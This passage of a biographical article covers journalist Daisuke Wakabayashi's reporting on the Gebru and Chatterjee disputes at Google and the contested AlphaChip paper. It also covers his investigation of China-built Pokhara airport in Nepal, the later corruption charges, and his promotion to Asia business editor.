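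On balance, Gebru's word, "fired," is closer than Google's, "resigned," though neither is exact. Gebru had offered to leave at a later date, but only if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and cut off her access immediately instead of letting her choose the date. It also faulted her conduct, which an employer need not do when it simply accepts a resignation. But saying only that Google fired her leaves out that she had threatened to leave.

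Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter condemning the company. Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she thought discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. The team had lost both its leaders in under three months. In June 2021 Google still maintained that Gebru had resigned. Gebru founded her own research institute that December.

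### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip paper

After Gebru left, Dean told Google's researchers that papers had to go through an approval process before publication. That process came up again in the next dispute, which Wakabayashi and Metz reported on 2 May 2022 in *Another Firing Among Google's A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord*. In March, Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager who had led a team that challenged one of the company's most celebrated papers.

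The paper, by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and others, had appeared in Nature in June 2021. It was about floorplanning, the stage of chip design when engineers decide where the large components go. A good arrangement keeps the wiring between them short. Mirhoseini and Goldie used reinforcement learning to train a program that places the components one at a time, receives a score for the result and improves over many attempts. They claimed that in under six hours the program could match or beat layouts that took human experts weeks. Google said it used the method to design its own AI chips.

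The Nature paper measured its program against an unspecified human expert, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022), a Reuters report. Chatterjee's team thought that this comparison was too easy. Their rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines", which somebody posted anonymously online in March 2022, compared the program with other software. Two simpler methods did better, one on a well-known public test and the other on Google's internal measure. Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University, told Reuters that he had never seen a paper in the field without a good point of comparison. Google replied that a human was the more relevant standard and that software licences had kept it from mentioning some tests.

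Google would not publish the rebuttal. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, told the Times that the company had "rigorously investigated the technical claims" and that the paper "did not meet our standards for publication". He did not say which claims had failed. Four people familiar with the matter told Wakabayashi and Metz that Chatterjee's team then wanted to take the refusal to Pichai and Alphabet's board, arguing that it broke the promise of scientific excellence in Google's 2018 AI principles. Google dismissed Chatterjee soon afterwards, confirming only that it had "terminated" him "with cause".

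The people also said the Nature paper had itself skipped the approval process that Dean had demanded after Gebru's departure. Google and Goldie replied that the paper differed too little from an earlier version to need full approval.

Goldie told the Times that Chatterjee had asked to manage the chip project in 2019 and that she and Mirhoseini had turned him down. She said he then waged "a campaign of misinformation" against them for more than two years and ignored the evidence they showed him. The article does not use the word harassment, but in a tweet Wakabayashi relayed an author's accusation that Chatterjee had harassed her and "impugned the work". Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings* noted that Google pointed to this tweet when asked for a further response. Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, denied the allegations, saying he had only sought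 openness about the science and had not leaked the rebuttal.

Chatterjee sued Google in California four days after the article appeared. In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) alleges that Google's researchers tuned their own program for each chip while running commercial rivals on default settings. He says that one rival tool failed to finish more than a third of its runs and that the researchers counted those failures as wins. He also says he feared that inflated claims would mislead a company then negotiating a $120 million cloud contract with Google. No court has tested these allegations. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that in July 2023 a judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss his whistleblower and wrongful termination claims. There appears to be no public report of a trial or settlement since.

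The science has had more attention than the lawsuit. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng, spent about a year rebuilding the method from the paper and Google's partly released code. Madden used their results to compare programs on 18 chip designs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*. On average, Google's method needed 35 percent more wiring than the best academic tool, while simulated annealing, a much older technique, needed 17 percent more. Igor Markov, another critic, calculated from the San Diego work that Google's program took 32 hours on a task that a commercial tool finished in about three minutes.

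In September 2023 Nature warned readers of doubts about the paper and withdrew a commentary that had accompanied it. Goldie and Mirhoseini replied that the San Diego study misrepresented their work and that Google's data centres were running chips laid out by their method, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). A year later Nature published an addendum from the authors instead of retracting the paper, and Google named the method AlphaChip. The company has since published a longer defence, which Data Center Dynamics covered in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Its main technical objection is that the San Diego group did not train the program on other chips first and gave it too little computing power.

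That objection may be sound, and Google could settle it by running AlphaChip on the public tests itself. Google gave Communications of the ACM no such results when the magazine asked. Working chips prove that the method is good enough to use, but not that it is better than the alternatives. Specialists still credit AlphaChip with opening a line of research. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) names it as the first system to treat component placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but faults it for learning too little from each attempt. On present evidence, Chatterjee's team had good reason to dispute the comparison, whatever the truth about how he treated his colleagues.

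### Criticism of the coverage

After the Chatterjee article appeared, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, accused Metz of leaving out Gebru's "ultimatum and list of demands". The commenter thought the aim was to build a story in which Google fires researchers for criticising research. The comment named only Metz, although Wakabayashi shared the byline and so shares the responsibility.

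The first charge is correct about the 2022 article. Wakabayashi and Metz wrote that Google "fired" Gebru after she criticised its approach to minority hiring and pushed to publish her paper, but they mentioned neither her conditions nor Google's position that she had resigned. Their December 2020 article included both, at least as it stood the following spring. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely, since they had already told Times readers about the conditions. But the omission is harder to excuse because they knew the facts and could have included them in a single clause.

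The complaint that the coverage merged separate cases into a single story is also largely fair. Wakabayashi and Metz described "a familiar pattern of dismissals and dueling claims of wrongdoing", and they opened by linking Chatterjee to Gebru and Mitchell. The cases did have connections, above all the approval process. But Gebru wanted to publish a warning about a technology, while Chatterjee wanted to show that his colleagues had overstated a result. Google said it fired Mitchell for taking documents. Gebru publicly rejected the parallel and said Chatterjee's case had nothing to do with censorship. Other outlets obscured the differences further. *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described Chatterjee as the third researcher Google had fired for critiquing its AI.

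Goldie's account does come late in the article, as the commenter also objected, but it runs to three paragraphs and includes her claim that Chatterjee could not back up his criticisms. The more serious omission is the accusation of harassment, which Wakabayashi thought worth telling his Twitter followers. The comment has flaws too, such as its assumption, which Google was then encouraging, that other researchers had replicated the chip work. The San Diego results have since made that much harder to maintain.

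Wakabayashi appears not to have publicly stated his own views on the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. His 2019 remark about Google's "identity crisis" concerned the company's character. His news articles are weak evidence of his opinions on AI, because the views in them are those of the people he and his co-authors interviewed.

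## Business reporting and editing in Asia

Wakabayashi moved to Seoul in 2022 to write about business and economics across Asia. For the first time in years, he was not covering one particular company, and much of his work was about China. That September, The Japan Times, which reprints many of his articles, ran one on electric cars. They passed 5 percent of new car sales in the United States that year, a level China had reached in 2018. The next month he wrote about how China's leader, Xi Jinping, was pressing companies to serve the Communist Party's aims.

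A year later, Wakabayashi, Bhadra Sharma and Claire Fu reported on the new international airport that a Chinese state-owned company had built in Pokhara, Nepal's second-largest city and a base for trekkers in the Annapurna mountains. The Times published their article, *China Got a Big Contract. Nepal Got Debt and a Pricey Airport*, on 16 October 2023.

### The airport at Pokhara

The airport cost $216 million. China CAMC Engineering, the construction arm of the state-owned conglomerate Sinomach, built it. Most of the money came from the Export-Import Bank of China, a state-owned lender. Under the 2016 financing agreement, a quarter of the loan was interest-free and the rest carried a 2 percent rate. The agreement ran for 20 years, including a grace period, and Nepal was to start repaying in 2026.

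The three reporters interviewed six people involved in the construction and examined thousands of pages of documents. They concluded that CAMC had repeatedly dictated terms to maximise its profits while dismantling Nepal's oversight of its work. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reprinted the article.

In 2011, before any bidding, Nepal's finance minister signed a secret memorandum promising to support CAMC's proposal, and the loan terms allowed only Chinese firms to bid. CAMC won with a bid of $305 million, almost twice Nepal's estimate, and lowered it by about 30 percent after Nepali politicians called the price outrageous and the bidding rigged. Nepalis already knew much of this. A politician had circulated the memorandum at a meeting of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, as Prasain (2025) recounts in *Record graft case filed over China-funded Pokhara airport*. The article's newer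 material was about the construction.

The budget had set aside $2.8 million for Nepal to hire consultants to check CAMC's work. CAMC and the Nepali side later cut this to $10,000 and spent the rest on other things. Murari Gautam, an engineer and one of the first consultants, told the reporters that CAMC had started work before any of them were in place. He said CAMC had no records of soil density tests under the runway, whose surface could crack if the soil wasn't dense enough, and had designed the drainage without historical rainfall data. Gautam, who resigned in November 2018, estimated that CAMC had charged double the market rate.

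The lender's inspectors were hardly independent. The Export-Import Bank appointed IPPR, a consulting firm that also belonged to Sinomach, and CAMC bought the firm in 2019. Nepal paid IPPR's fees out of the loan. Jacky Zhao, the firm's deputy team leader on the project, said his bosses had told him only to make sure that it produced "an airport and not a chicken farm", two terms that sound similar in Mandarin. He also said IPPR had given the bank false résumés. His wife, Wang Hui, worked there as an accountant, and someone had altered her diploma to change her degree from Chinese to financial management.

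The reporters disclosed that IPPR had dismissed Zhao and Wang in 2022, which the two said was retaliation for their complaints about $11,000 in unpaid expenses. Even without their account, there was a conflict of interest, because CAMC owned the firm that was supposed to inspect it.

One long, disturbing passage has no bearing on the airport's price or quality. It describes how CAMC's site manager struck and killed a pedestrian in 2019 after drinking. The victim's brother said the company offered the family two million rupees and space for a coffee shop in the terminal, then stopped answering his calls once the manager was free. An appeal court found that neither alcohol nor careless driving had played a part.

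Pokhara's airport needed foreign passengers to repay the loan. A 2014 study that CAMC commissioned had forecast 280,000 a year from 2025, but when the article appeared there were no international flights. India, which distrusts Chinese infrastructure projects in the region, had not approved the routes that Nepal's largest airline wanted to fly. Flydubai has since begun regular flights to Dubai, in September 2026, and its first two planes landed about four-fifths full, according to figures in The Kathmandu Post's *Pokhara-Dubai flights take off* (2026).

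CAMC and IPPR did not answer the reporters' questions. China's ambassador, Chen Song, had praised the airport's engineering and called it part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and building abroad. Nepal quietly rejected that label. Krishna Paudel, an engineer at Nepal's Civil Aviation Authority, said the authority's staff and outside consultants had overseen the work, but admitted that CAMC "never budges from its stance". Nepali officials had asked China to turn the loan into a grant, according to local media. Nepal formally asked in August 2024, and China declined.

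### The inquiry and the charges

Shortly after the article came out, Nepal's anti-corruption agency, the Commission for the Investigation of Abuse of Authority, raided the aviation authority's offices in Pokhara and seized documents. The same three reporters covered the inquiry that November in *In Nepal, New $216 Million Airport Made by China Is Being Investigated* (2023), part of which is available on Architexturez, an architecture website. The commission also asked the authority's head, Pradeep Adhikari, for construction records. It later summoned him to explain his delay in handing them over, according to Online Khabar's *Pokhara Airport caught in geopolitical and corruption crossfire*.

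The inquiry then stalled, and a parliamentary subcommittee later blamed political interference. In May 2025 the Public Accounts Committee sent the subcommittee's report to the commission and told it to investigate. That September, youth-led protests against corruption brought down the government. According to Nepal News' *Everything You Need to Know About Pokhara International Airport Corruption Case* (2026), these two events allowed the commission to proceed.

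On 7 December 2025, prosecutors charged 55 people and CAMC at the Special Court, which tries corruption cases. Those charged included five former ministers, three engineering academics, CAMC's chairman, Wang Bo, and its regional general manager, Liu Shengcheng. Prosecutors allege that the defendants inflated the cost by $74.34 million, the difference between an earlier approved estimate of $169.69 million and a contract worth $244.04 million with tax and contingencies. An overcharge of 44 percent would be very large, but well short of the doubling that Murari Gautam suggested. Reuters' *Nepal charges 55 officials, Chinese firm in airport graft case, officials say* (2025) reported that none of the accused could be reached for comment.

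A week later the commission brought a separate case against a former head of the project, accusing him of having more wealth than his known income could explain.

On 22 March 2026, prosecutors filed the charges closest to the Times article, against 21 defendants including Wang. The charges concern the cut in the consultants' budget from $2.8 million to $10,000, the same figures that Wakabayashi, Sharma and Fu had published. But Prasain (2026) reports in *Third graft case filed over China-funded Pokhara airport, 21 charged* that prosecutors also allege the aviation authority hired a consultancy outside the terms of CAMC's contract and paid it from a separate budget. That deal was worth 429 million rupees, or about $3.8 million at the exchange rate prosecutors used in the first case. Nepal spent far more on supervision than the $10,000 that a reader of the Times could easily have thought was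 all it had left. This gives some support to Paudel's account, though the spending does not prove that the consultants supervised anything well.

On 7 May 2026 the commission charged 14 defendants, including CAMC, Wang and a former finance minister, Gyanendra Bahadur Karki, over tax exemptions worth 3.62 billion rupees. CAMC's price had included taxes. Prosecutors say officials later excused the company from paying them, so it kept the money. Karki told investigators that he had approved the arrangement in good faith on official advice. A former finance secretary said nobody had told his ministry that the original contract ruled out exemptions, according to Dahal (2026), in *CIAA charges ex-finance minister Karki, 13 others*.

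CAMC denied wrongdoing in a statement it published in Nepal's state-owned newspapers after the parliamentary report. Chen, who was about to leave his post when the first charges came, asked the interim prime minister, Sushila Karki, to keep China and Chinese companies out of the case. According to Nepal News, he argued that a state-owned company could not be involved in corruption under Chinese law. Karki replied that she could not interfere with the commission.

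None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict. In June 2026 the Special Court jailed Sanjiv Gautam, a former head of the aviation authority, pending trial, according to the newspaper Kantipur (2026). An order in October kept him there, Online Khabar reported. In August the court granted Adhikari bail in the tax case, but he stayed in custody over another corruption case, according to Peoples' Review's *Adhikari granted bail in Pokhara Airport graft case* (2026).

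The court was still gathering evidence on 6 November, when it ordered details of the Chinese loan and the payments, Online Khabar reported. On 3 December, a university in Pokhara appointed one of the defendants, Ram Krishna Timalsena, as an adjunct professor, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gandaki University appoints airport corruption case defendant as adjunct professor* (2026). Timalsena had led the panel that recommended the $216 million price.

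In a 2026 memo to the Times staff, Ellen Pollock gave the article too much credit when she wrote that it had "resulted in a local investigation and charges". Nepalis had complained about the project as early as 2012 to the commission, which shelved an inquiry in March 2014. The article may well have helped revive that inquiry, since the raid followed quickly, but Nepal News attributes the new fieldwork to a fresh complaint. The charges came two years later, after the parliamentary report and the fall of a government. The auditor general had separately questioned the tax exemptions, which the article did not mention.

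The article more clearly deserves credit for interviewing insiders and for reporting the cut in the consultants' budget more than two years before anyone was charged over it. Its account of the Nepali side now looks mild, because it described officials as having little construction experience and being reluctant to push back against CAMC, whereas prosecutors accuse them of colluding with the company.

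### Other reporting from Seoul

Two of his stories about China cover the loss of independent information about its economy. In May 2023 he wrote about a police crackdown on consulting firms with foreign ties, which alarmed foreign executives weeks after a senior official had told them they were "family". In January 2024 he reported that censors were blocking gloomy commentary on the economy, and even financial analysis, while share prices fell and the property market collapsed. The campaign was wider than usual because it reached mainstream commentators.

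In September 2024 he wrote about businesses benefiting from China's ageing population. Births had fallen about 6 percent in 2023, to 9 million, and preschool enrolment had dropped nearly 12 percent. He returned to the property crisis in 2025.

He has covered two fights over family companies in South Korea. LG's chairman, Koo Bon-moo, died in 2018 without a will, leaving an estate worth an estimated $1.5 billion, including an 11 percent stake in the company. In December 2023, Wakabayashi reported that Koo's widow and daughters accused his adopted son and other executives of tricking them out of their inheritance to strengthen the son's claim to LG. In 2025, he covered the struggle between two prominent families for control of Korea Zinc, the world's largest zinc producer. His other subjects that year included South Korea's rise as an exporter of beauty products, the effect of tariffs on small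 businesses, and why cat food might stop coming from Thailand.

Some of these articles may have shared bylines. Wakabayashi's author page at The Japan Times lists most of them without naming co-authors, but it also names none for the November 2023 story about Nepal, which he wrote with Sharma and Fu.

### Asia business editor

On 2 February 2026 Pollock announced that Wakabayashi would become Asia business editor and remain based in Seoul. The job covers business, economics and technology across the region, including China, so he now directs other reporters' work on subjects he used to cover. He reports to Rich Barbieri, who was moving from Seoul to London to become international business editor.

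Pollock wrote that she and Pui-Wing Tam, who had edited his Amazon investigation, had been trying for years to convince him that he would make a great editor. In the memo, which Roush reproduces, Tam calls him "a fearless digger" whose interest often scared technology companies, and a mentor who shared his reporting techniques with colleagues. Because this praise comes from his employer's promotion announcement, Amazon's angry rebuttal is better evidence that companies found him difficult, though only his colleagues can judge him as a mentor.

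No change in his post appears to have been announced since. It is unclear how often he still writes under his own byline.
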